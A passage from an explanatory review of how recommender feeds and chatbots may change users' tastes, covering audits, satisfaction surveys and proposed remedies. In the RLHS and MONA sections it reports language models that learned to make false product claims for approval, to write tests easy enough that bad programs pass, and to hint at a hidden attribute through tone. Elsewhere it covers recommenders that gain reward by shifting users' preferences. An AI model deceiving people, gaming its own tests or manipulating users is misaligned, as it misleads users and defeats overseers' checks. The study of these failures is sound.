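Recommendations are also not necessarily to blame when users' social networks are uniform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit in which bots on Twitter built networks with or without the "Who to Follow" suggestions. The bots that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks. They all chose accounts by a partly random rule that stood in for users' preferences, so the result is less direct evidence than one based on real people's choices.

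Researchers can also use bots to test whether a feed adjusts when people change their minds. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's history onto new accounts, much as the YouTube study had done. Some of the copies then skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested".

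Both kinds of signal reduced the number of videos on the topic, and pressing the button usually worked better. But when accounts went back to watching such videos, the topic often took over their feeds again. This happened less with sports betting than with cooking or fitness. The test does not show whether a returning topic is unwelcome, because the bots behave the same way in either case. Someone who has started cooking again may be glad to see recipes, while someone trying to stop gambling may regret having watched one clip about odds.

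### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot can tailor an argument to one person, so it might change opinions more than a feed of other people's posts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested chatbot persuasion over a longer period than most persuasion experiments. Participants first spent four weeks getting familiar with a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters to three groups for eight weeks.

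One group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Treatment | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) |
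|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Both changes are in the direction the chatbot argued. The one-point figure cannot be distinguished from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. The researchers paid participants for at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had had one that touched on basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, and the share reached 60% by the end. If the covert argument affected only that 60%, its average effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

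A separate test suggests that the effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to influence opinions. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, it had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use. Their result is reassuring about the risk of a company secretly instructing a chatbot to promote a policy. It is weaker evidence about a feed that learns from engagement, because the researchers chose the target and the chatbot was not rewarded for changing anyone's views. A learning system could settle on whichever tastes were easiest to move, and a feed chooses the subject of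 each item without the user raising it. X's ranking shifted an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in about seven weeks, but that index covered different opinions, so the two effects can be compared only roughly.

### Holdout groups and internal documents

Outsiders can rarely run an experiment for more than a few months, but a company can keep a random group of users on an old version of its ranking for a year or longer, which lets it detect harm that builds up slowly.

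Suppose a new ranking makes each remaining user watch 5% more but also makes an extra 1% of users leave every month. After two weeks, total viewing is about 4.5% higher than in the holdout group. The difference disappears during the fifth month, and after a year total viewing is 7% lower. A company that stopped the test after two weeks would record a success. As described earlier, Pinterest discovered only through longer measurement that one of its changes was driving away less frequent users. The comparison works only if the company counts everyone it assigned to each group, including those who have left.

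A company can also use a holdout group to help detect preference shift. After a year on different rankings, both groups would receive the same feed, chosen without reference to their recent behaviour. If they still clicked on different things, the two rankings had probably changed their tastes, habits or expectations. An auditor would also need to compare the accounts they followed, since the experiment on X showed that these can make a ranking's effect last after the ranking changes.

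Even a long holdout misses changes that reach both groups, such as creators adapting to a new ranking. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the 2020 election study, which could not detect an effect of ranking on what people post. Iyer notes that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what the friends passed on. To measure such effects, a company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language community. It would then have only a few groups to compare, and an election or a football tournament in one of them could affect the result more than the ranking did.

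Internal documents may be the only way for an outsider to learn what long tests found. They can also show what a feed was meant to do when its behaviour leaves that unclear. Facebook's memos on "meaningful social interactions", for example, show that its data scientists had linked the new ranking to angrier political content, and that their managers could have known this. Engineers also publish some evidence of purpose themselves, as Kuaishou's did with their aim of "mutual stickiness".

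Courts and regulators can compel companies to hand over internal records. The most useful are the results of randomised tests, which other researchers can check. An employee's worried message shows that someone suspected harm, but not whether they were right or how large the harm was. Lawyers also select the messages that help their side. A ruling that a design is addictive applies a legal standard, and it adds to the evidence about feeds only if the case revealed new measurements.

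### Whether changing people pays

A feed that demonstrably changes its users might be doing so by accident. To show user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, an auditor would have to show that the system recommends something different because changing people earns it more reward.

The findings from X are consistent with that but do not establish it. Switching on the ranking increased engagement and led users to follow more conservative activists. A myopic system could produce the same result by promoting posts with many likes and replies, some of which happened to come from activists whom people then followed. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that such effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Researchers who observe only the finished feed cannot tell these explanations apart.

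The browser-extension study gives some reason to doubt that hostile posts increase engagement. Changing the number of hostile posts made no significant difference to how often people visited X, how long they spent there or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. But the study could have missed small effects. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in the control group. Chance could explain that difference among 529 people, but a company could measure it precisely among millions. The study was also too short to test whether people who had become more hostile would use X more in later months.

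A company could test for tampering more directly by training two versions of a recommender on the same data, one with a long horizon and one that counts only the next response, and giving each to a random group of users. If the long-horizon version is tampering, it should get less engagement than the other at first, as the simulated recommender did in its polarising phase. Its users' tastes should then change in a way that raises engagement enough to make up for the loss, and the change should persist when both groups move to the same feed.

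Early lost clicks alone would not show that a system is steering users' tastes, because a system that is exploring also shows people items they may not like. Exploration should decrease as the system learns about a user, and it does not require changing her tastes. The auditor could therefore repeat the test with users whose tastes the system already predicts well. If the system still showed them items that lost clicks at first but reliably changed what they wanted later, exploration would be a poor explanation.

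## Asking users what was worth seeing

A company can ask users whether they were glad to see an item. But few people would tolerate a question after every video, and a feed has to rank items its user has not seen yet. Companies therefore ask about a small random sample of viewings, train a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Random surveys have an advantage over like buttons because a small minority of users produces most of the likes on a service. Fans or opponents can also organise to press a button, but they cannot choose who receives a survey.

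### How Facebook Reels uses the answers

In 2026 Meta described how it does this for short videos on Facebook:

1. In a random share of viewing sessions, the app asks how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. This brings in thousands of answers a day.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who gets the survey and who responds.
3. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model has already made about the same viewer and video.
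4. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

The weighting matters because the people who answer are not typical. Suppose half of all viewings come from regular users, who answer 4% of surveys and are satisfied 80% of the time. The other half come from occasional users, who answer 1% and are satisfied 40% of the time. The raw answers would show 72% satisfaction, but the true figure is 60%. Giving each answer from an occasional user four times the weight corrects the estimate. But if the unhappiest people in both groups ignore surveys, weighting by group won't reveal their dissatisfaction. A Google paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, addresses this kind of bias in a large system that also combines predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement.

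Meta previously used simple rules to guess what interested people. When those rules picked out a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, a figure known as precision. The new model raised precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%, and its overall accuracy was 71.5%, up from 59.5%. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test data matched the viewer's interests. For 1,000 videos, the results would look roughly like this:

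| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly picked as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Videos rightly passed over | 416 | 456 |

The old rules were slightly less accurate than assuming that no video ever matched, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks still don't match.

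Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is strong evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers improves the actual answers, but weaker evidence that people were better off, because Meta judged the result partly by the same survey that the model had learned to predict. Because ratings and engagement both rose, the test also cannot show what Meta would do if raising one lowered the other.

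A video can also match someone's interests without being worth seeing. A man who is trying to stop gambling could truthfully say that a clip about betting odds matches his interests a great deal.

### Three questions about the same feed

The choice of question therefore matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three questions using surveys in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared immediately after a video, whether the viewer had watched or skipped it. The researchers then tested whether answers to each question helped predict if the viewer would come back to watch videos the next day.

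| What the survey asked | Answers | Accuracy of the next-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (forecast without a survey) | – | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched their interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Whether it was worth their time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How likely they were to return for more like it | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Among people with little recorded history, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

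The three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each type of content and compared the averages. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. The correlation with time well spent was 0.69 for practical or uplifting subjects such as learning and DIY. It was only 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities, technology and fashion, so people's wish to see more of these was less closely related to whether the videos had been worth their time.

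Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the question about returning because it predicts retention. That link is hardly surprising, since the question asks people to forecast their own return. Someone who opens an app compulsively can also answer "very likely" and wish it were otherwise, so the answer is not an endorsement. Of the three questions, the one about time well spent comes closest to considered judgement, but a company that chose its survey question by how well it predicts retention would discard it. The survey can then lead the company back to retention, the aim it already had.

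The question still has some merit, because people seldom plan to return to something they find worthless. The failure of "worth your time" is also less serious than it looks, because an answer about one video could easily add nothing to a next-day forecast even if worthwhile feeds keep more users over several years.

To use the answers, the researchers trained a model to predict the probability *p* that a viewer would say they were likely to return. The ranking formula then adjusts each video's score:

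- if *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus
- if *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts a penalty proportional to 0.38 − *p*
- otherwise it leaves the score alone

They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted videos would deserve it, and accepted 60% for the demoted ones. A 14-day A/B test gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
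| Skip rate | −0.19% |
| Reported content | −1.4% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% |

The gain in sessions is tiny, amounting to one extra visit in about four and a half years for someone who opens the app twice a day. Reports and "not interested" feedback fell by more, and these falls are better evidence that the feed served people well, because both are complaints about particular videos. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts and test cover too short a period to establish any longer-run value to users. The preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), described the question as capturing "longer term user intentions", a phrase that does not appear in the published abstract.

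According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have also chosen questions for the results they give, experimenting with wording until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. A platform can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

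Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, they mostly choose 4 or 5. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

### How little the answers cover

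Even a well-chosen question gets few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that a Kuaishou short-video service shows its survey on about 0.5% of views, and that people answer fewer than 2% of the surveys they see. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 300 videos a day would answer about once a month at most.

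Nearly every survey score in the ranking is therefore a model's prediction. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that these predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A correlation that weak can still be useful. If predictions and answers both follow normal distributions, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions would get actual answers about half a standard deviation above average, compared with about 2.7 standard deviations if the predictions were perfect.

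Sparse answers also have little influence on a model that learns from billions of clicks. Kuaishou's engineers gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which training on clicks cannot overwrite. They then trained the main ranking model to favour whichever video in a pair users had preferred in the survey.

In a week-long test of the system in two parts of the service, "satisfied" responses rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other. "Dissatisfied" responses fell by 0.65% and 1.13% respectively, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

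Li and colleagues checked the survey's validity by comparing its answers with behaviour. Users engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying, which suggests that they were not tapping at random. But matching engagement is an odd standard for a survey meant to correct engagement, because such a survey is most useful where the two differ.

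### Answers given in the moment

Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, once they have watched seven seconds or half of it. Li and colleagues chose this timing to measure the immediate experience. The answers record enjoyment more than considered judgement. The woman who watched prank clips until midnight would probably have tapped "satisfied" under most of them.

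YouTube tries to get closer to viewers' considered judgement by asking them to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It asks those who give a low or high rating why. Time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". YouTube trains a model on some of the answers to predict how everyone else would respond, and uses the rest to check the predictions.

Valued watch time is still measured in minutes. If the woman gave the pranks four stars each, they would add most of an hour, while the radiator video would add at most four minutes, even with five stars. YouTube's help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the company's two goals for recommendations, but in this survey viewers rate one video at a time.

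Ratings of single videos can miss the problem the two-self model describes, where each clip is pleasant but the session is too long. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Controlling for the gap halved the effect of session length. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used a productivity app, when scrolling was more likely to displace sleep or work.

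This was a small study, mostly of undergraduates. Participants also reported the gap themselves, and someone who regrets a session may decide afterwards that they had meant to leave sooner. But the result fits the larger studies that Ahmed and colleagues review. In one, covering 86,402 sessions of app use, a session's length didn't predict how meaningful or problematic it felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did matter. None of the three questions that Meta's researchers compared covers that.

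### Judgements made later

Waiting before asking users about a session would give them time to reflect. Some platforms already ask about a person's last session when the next one begins, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The delay may be from an hour to several weeks. This method misses people who have stopped coming back, and to include them, a company would have to contact a random sample of past users outside the app.

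Later and broader questions are also harder to use for ranking. If someone says the next day that an evening was wasted, the answer does not show which of 29 clips was to blame. Even large changes to a feed barely affect general satisfaction. In a 2018 test, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in their general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform suggested asking about a session as a useful compromise between asking about an item and asking about life as a whole.

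There is little published evidence on how people judge feeds in hindsight. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by researchers who run a news recommender for volunteers, found little or no published work on how users' experience of such systems changes over time. No public experiment appears to have ranked a large feed by what people said about it days or weeks later.

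The closest evidence comes from chatbots. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise simulated shoppers who could not see the products' features themselves. A larger language model played the shoppers and compared the advice they received. It did this right after the conversation in one version of the training, and in another only after it was shown how the purchase had turned out.

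The researchers also scored each purchase. A suitable product scored 1 at the lowest available price and less if it was more expensive. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. When the chatbot learned from immediate judgements, satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. When it learned from judgements made in hindsight, satisfaction and purchase scores rose together. In a smaller test with real people, the chatbot trained on hindsight also led to better choices and greater satisfaction.

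Hindsight works here because the chatbot's exaggeration cannot change whether the television has 8K resolution, and the shopper finds out. A feed's user often makes no such discovery. If months of quarrelsome posts have given her a taste for quarrels, she will judge the posts in hindsight by that taste and may well approve. Delayed judgement therefore guards against false promises and passing temptations, but much less against user tampering.

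### When the answers become the target

Survey answers are also a proxy for what was worth seeing, and ranking a feed by them rewards anything that improves the answers. The chatbots trained on thumbs-ups showed that a system can earn approval without giving people anything they would want on reflection.

The prediction model is one weak point. Meta's small model relies partly on predicted engagement, so a video that raises those predictions can also raise its predicted survey answer, whatever people would say about it. Comparing predictions with new, randomly sampled survey answers would expose such errors, and YouTube holds back some answers for this purpose. This comparison can show whether a model predicts the star ratings correctly, but not whether the ratings measure the right thing.

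Creators can adapt to surveys as well. Although they cannot choose who receives one, they can learn which kinds of video get favourable answers, such as those that assure viewers that their side is right.

An experiment with Twitter data illustrates this last risk. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated in the audit described earlier and made a list of that person's ten favourites. These lists contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's own selection, and readers reported feeling happier and less angry.

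But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side stayed about as common. The ranking had only twenty tweets to choose from, which may have included few civil ones from opponents, so a ranking that drew on thousands might do better. Still, people can sincerely want a feed that flatters their side, and endorse it on reflection.

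YouTube does not always treat satisfaction as enough reason to recommend a video. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, it said that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that it does not want to recommend them. On such subjects, human evaluators' judgements of quality can override the survey results. This protects viewers from misinformation they would be satisfied with, but it also puts the company's judgement above theirs.

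### Whether a mix of signals is harder to game

Defenders of these systems can reply that no company ranks by surveys alone. YouTube combines surveys with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and a video with an inflated score on one signal should score poorly on the others.

The argument is sound if the signals go wrong for different reasons. In the earlier example of Goodhart's law with normally distributed errors, an item that scored 4 on one measure had an expected true value of 2. If an item averages 4 on two such measures with independent errors, its expected true value is about 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only 2.1. A survey model built on engagement predictions is likely to share many of their errors, so adding it may help less than adding a signal from another source.

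The weight given to survey scores also matters. Suppose a misleading thumbnail raises a video's engagement score by 3 points and lowers its survey score by 1. If the feed simply adds the two scores, the video gains 2 points and creators will keep using the trick. The trick hurts the video only if the survey score has more than three times the weight of engagement, or if a bad survey score can block a video outright.

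Some evidence favours mixing in signals that do not come from the viewer. Milli and colleagues tried a second version of their list, which broke ties between tweets that people liked equally by favouring those less hostile towards the other side. This version greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

Facebook removed several of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube's demotion of tabloid material, described earlier, lowered watch time by 0.5% in the first three weeks but later raised it.

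In both cases the extra signal eventually helped the company as well. The published survey tests all succeeded commercially too, with engagement or retention rising alongside the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues found that some survey predictions correlate with long-term retention and others do not, depending on the wording. Companies have an obvious reason to deploy the ones that do. If survey answers favoured showing people less, or letting them go sooner, a company would have to give those answers enough weight to reduce engagement permanently, and no published test describes a company doing so.

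## Limiting how a system may change its users

Because survey answers give little protection against a feed that changes what users like, some researchers have tried to alter the learning system so that it receives no reward, or a penalty, for changing people. Most of their methods compare how a person has changed with how that person would otherwise have changed, and choosing that baseline is harder than the engineering.

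### How selection undoes a short horizon

In principle, a myopic system has no incentive to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the way engineers select such systems can reintroduce that incentive.

A myopic learner normally behaves as though it could gain nothing by making its users more predictable, and Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so hidden. To find out what reveals it, they built a small game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

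| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more reward immediately, so a myopic learner should defect. But always defecting yields −0.5 per step, while always cooperating yields 0. Cooperating represents giving up immediate reward to change the world in a way that increases later reward, which a myopic system is not supposed to do.

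Ordinary myopic learners defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Suppose it compares their rewards at every tenth step. A learner that has been cooperating scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Selection therefore favours learners that act as if they plan ahead, even though none of them does. In large populations the learners often ended up cooperating.

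This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. The same correlation misled Q-learning without an outer loop. Even with a horizon of one step, it settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible.

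Companies also have outer loops, such as Meta's tuning of Instagram's weights, described earlier. The game shows that an auditor who finds a one-step horizon in the code should also ask how the company chose that code, although the game doesn't show that tuning like Meta's changes anyone's tastes.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several learners in several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. If half the learners cooperate, a defector receives this benefit half the time and averages a reward of 0, while a cooperator averages −0.5, so the outer loop now copies defectors.

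In the game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop. It worked less well when there were only ten learners and a comparison after every step. The learners then still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made them more interested in that type, and users became more active when the top article suited them. When an outer loop kept the most accurate of 20 recommenders, accuracy rose sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, the outer loop slightly reduced drift, so a trial with a weak early model could miss the problem.

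Swapping did not significantly reduce the drift in this simulation. The same move is right in every copy of the prisoner's dilemma, but the best article in one copy of the news feed may be a poor choice in another. The copies start with identical users, whose tastes then diverge because different recommenders serve them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping at first slowed both learning and drift. Later, the varied experience made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed people their favourite topics more reliably, and the users ended up further from where they had started.

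### Foresight without credit for results

Even a perfectly enforced short horizon has drawbacks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a myopic system has no reason to avoid it. The paper also describes Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos but will become a believer if he sees one. The system loses 100 points for the first video and gains 100 for each later one, so converting Bob raises its total score only if it counts at least three steps. A shorter horizon protects Bob but does not discourage clickbait. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

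*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method meant to keep the foresight without the danger. It trains a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's advance opinion of how useful the action will be later, but not on what happens afterwards. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. The model trained with the new method passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs.

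The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on them from the summaries alone. When approval came from a rater's view of the summary, the model kept nationality out. When the researchers instead calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the summaries began to hint at nationality through their tone.

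By that standard, the forecasts that Pinterest and Taobao add to their rankings would not qualify, because they are based on what users later did. A feed using this method would need somebody to judge in advance whether a beginner's guitar lesson is likely to be good for a viewer, and nobody appears to have tried this. The method also can't correct faults that take only one step, such as a flattering reply from a chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because it can reduce performance and they think closer monitoring is the better remedy.

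### Blocking the path through preferences

In the causal diagram described earlier, one path to reward runs through changes in the user's preferences. The 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues proposes keeping the system's long horizon but giving it no credit for reward that comes through that path. The paper calls preferences a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them.

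Its main illustration is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The new method scores each plan as though the person would stay put whatever the robot did, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

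A feed that worked this way would score future clicks by the tastes the user would have had under some default. In the earlier example of a user who reads 30 political articles, opening with seven from the other side earned about 18 clicks, while always agreeing with the user earned 12. If the scoring holds the user's chance of clicking on articles they agree with at 0.4, the polarising plan scores only 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks, which is less than the 12 for always agreeing.

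Fixed tastes would go out of date when people change for their own reasons, such as starting a new job. The method can reduce this problem by starting from the user's present tastes at each decision, provided that no decision gets credit for later changes in those tastes. Designers can also replace fixed tastes with a simulation of how the user's tastes would develop under a default system that the designers trust, or with a simple rule for how tastes usually drift.

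Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in the simulated news feed. Each reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The simulated default did slightly better than the others.

None of them stopped the drift. These users come to like whatever they see, so even a random feed changed them somewhat, and an accurate feed changed them more. The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but the system can still change them as a side effect. Its inventors therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that any influence the system has no incentive to exert be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. The condition would fail for the viewer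 whose interest in cycling faded under a feed that did not plan ahead.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because engineers must know what a user would have clicked on with different preferences. Experiments alone cannot reveal this beyond a single step, so engineers need a simulator or strong assumptions. They must also decide which changes are off limits. In the news feed, Farquhar and colleagues counted users' interests as delicate but let the recommender build loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service.

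### Penalising the shift itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, address the changes a recommender causes in its users as well as its incentive to cause them. They want a company to predict how a new recommender would change people before any real person uses it.

The prediction starts from logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. A model learns to infer the preferences behind those choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Engineers can then run a new recommender against the model. The recommender offers items, the model predicts which one the user will pick and what the user will like next, and the process repeats for as many steps as the engineers choose.

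To judge the predicted changes, the paper defines "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust not to do much harm. It tries two. In one, tastes stay where they began. In the other, they develop as they would if the user received random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective adds the value of each chosen item under these tastes to its ordinary value:

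score = value by current tastes + value by initial tastes + value by tastes under a random feed

Suppose a viewer has acquired a taste for quarrels. A new quarrel is worth 0.9 to her now, but would have been worth 0.2 by her original tastes and 0.3 by the tastes a random feed would have given her, for a total score of 1.4. A gardening video worth 0.6 by all three sets of tastes scores 1.8. The penalised objective therefore picks the gardening video, whereas ranking by engagement would pick the quarrel.

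The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes lie on a circle. Users choose more predictably at certain points on the circle, so a system gains by moving their tastes there. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 runs, calculated from the users' true preferences.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
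| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by gathering users in one small region of the circle, where they chose items that scored slightly below zero by their original tastes. The myopic system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon system's choices scored highest by users' original tastes, so planning ahead can also help a system avoid changing its users.

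The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss. A company might disagree, since gains of a fraction of one per cent counted as worth having in the live tests described earlier. The penalised system's total is also high partly because its training rewarded the same quantities that make up the total.

A better test of the method assumes that nobody knows the users' true preferences. The researchers trained their predictive model on 7,500 logged sequences of ten interactions and then trained recommenders entirely against that model. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36, so learning from logs was good enough. The model overestimated the harmful, unpenalised system's total at 7.17 but still ranked the two correctly. A company using the model to compare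 the systems would have chosen the right one, but a company that set a fixed limit on acceptable change might have approved the harmful one.

### A module that discourages long sessions

The methods so far try to protect people's tastes. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses excessive use, with a recommender made of two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses a point when use goes on too long.

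The simulated users also have two parts, one that acts from habit and one that plans, much like those in *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), an earlier simulation of social media overuse. Each user can do something good for their wellbeing, wait, or open the app. A short visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long visits have after-effects that leave the user worse off. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user and compared the design with a recommender whose two modules both pursued engagement.

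When both modules pursued engagement, users for whom most content was addictive usually fell into addictive behaviour, and those for whom little of it was addictive gradually left the app. Few reached a balance between using the app and doing other things. More users did with the opposed modules, but many of them later gave up the app altogether, which a company would be unlikely to accept. Slowing the engagement module helped, because the other module then had time to learn how to prevent long sessions. The most successful version let both modules learn from every interaction. It substantially reduced addictive behaviour in every group, according to the paper "without sacrificing engagement".

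That last result depends on how the simulation works. In the simulation, a feed that sometimes discourages use can keep its users at a moderate level of use, but real users might leave for a rival that never does this. The designers also decide when a session becomes too long, which for the woman who watched prank clips until midnight could be at the second clip or the twentieth.

### No trial on real users

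No public study appears to have tested any of these remedies on the users of a real feed. The evidence for swapping, blocking the causal path, penalties and paired modules all comes from simulations in which the researchers built in the effect that each remedy was meant to control. Researchers have run the overseer method on real language models, but on coding and loan tasks.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that YouTube's published live tests of long-horizon recommenders did not measure how users' preferences formed. The tests showed which videos the new method promoted and how much watch time rose, with one component adding 0.85%, but they did not establish whether the gain came from accounting for how recommendations change users over time.

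One reason is that nobody can observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in their 2022 study because they needed true preferences to check their estimates against. Another reason is that researchers have limited access to deployed systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that monitoring a deployed recommender usually requires its owner's permission, which owners seldom give for research that could embarrass them. A company could test a penalty itself with the year-long holdout design described earlier, but it would have to accept lower engagement in one group for the whole year, with no guarantee of a measurable benefit.

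### Which version of the user should count

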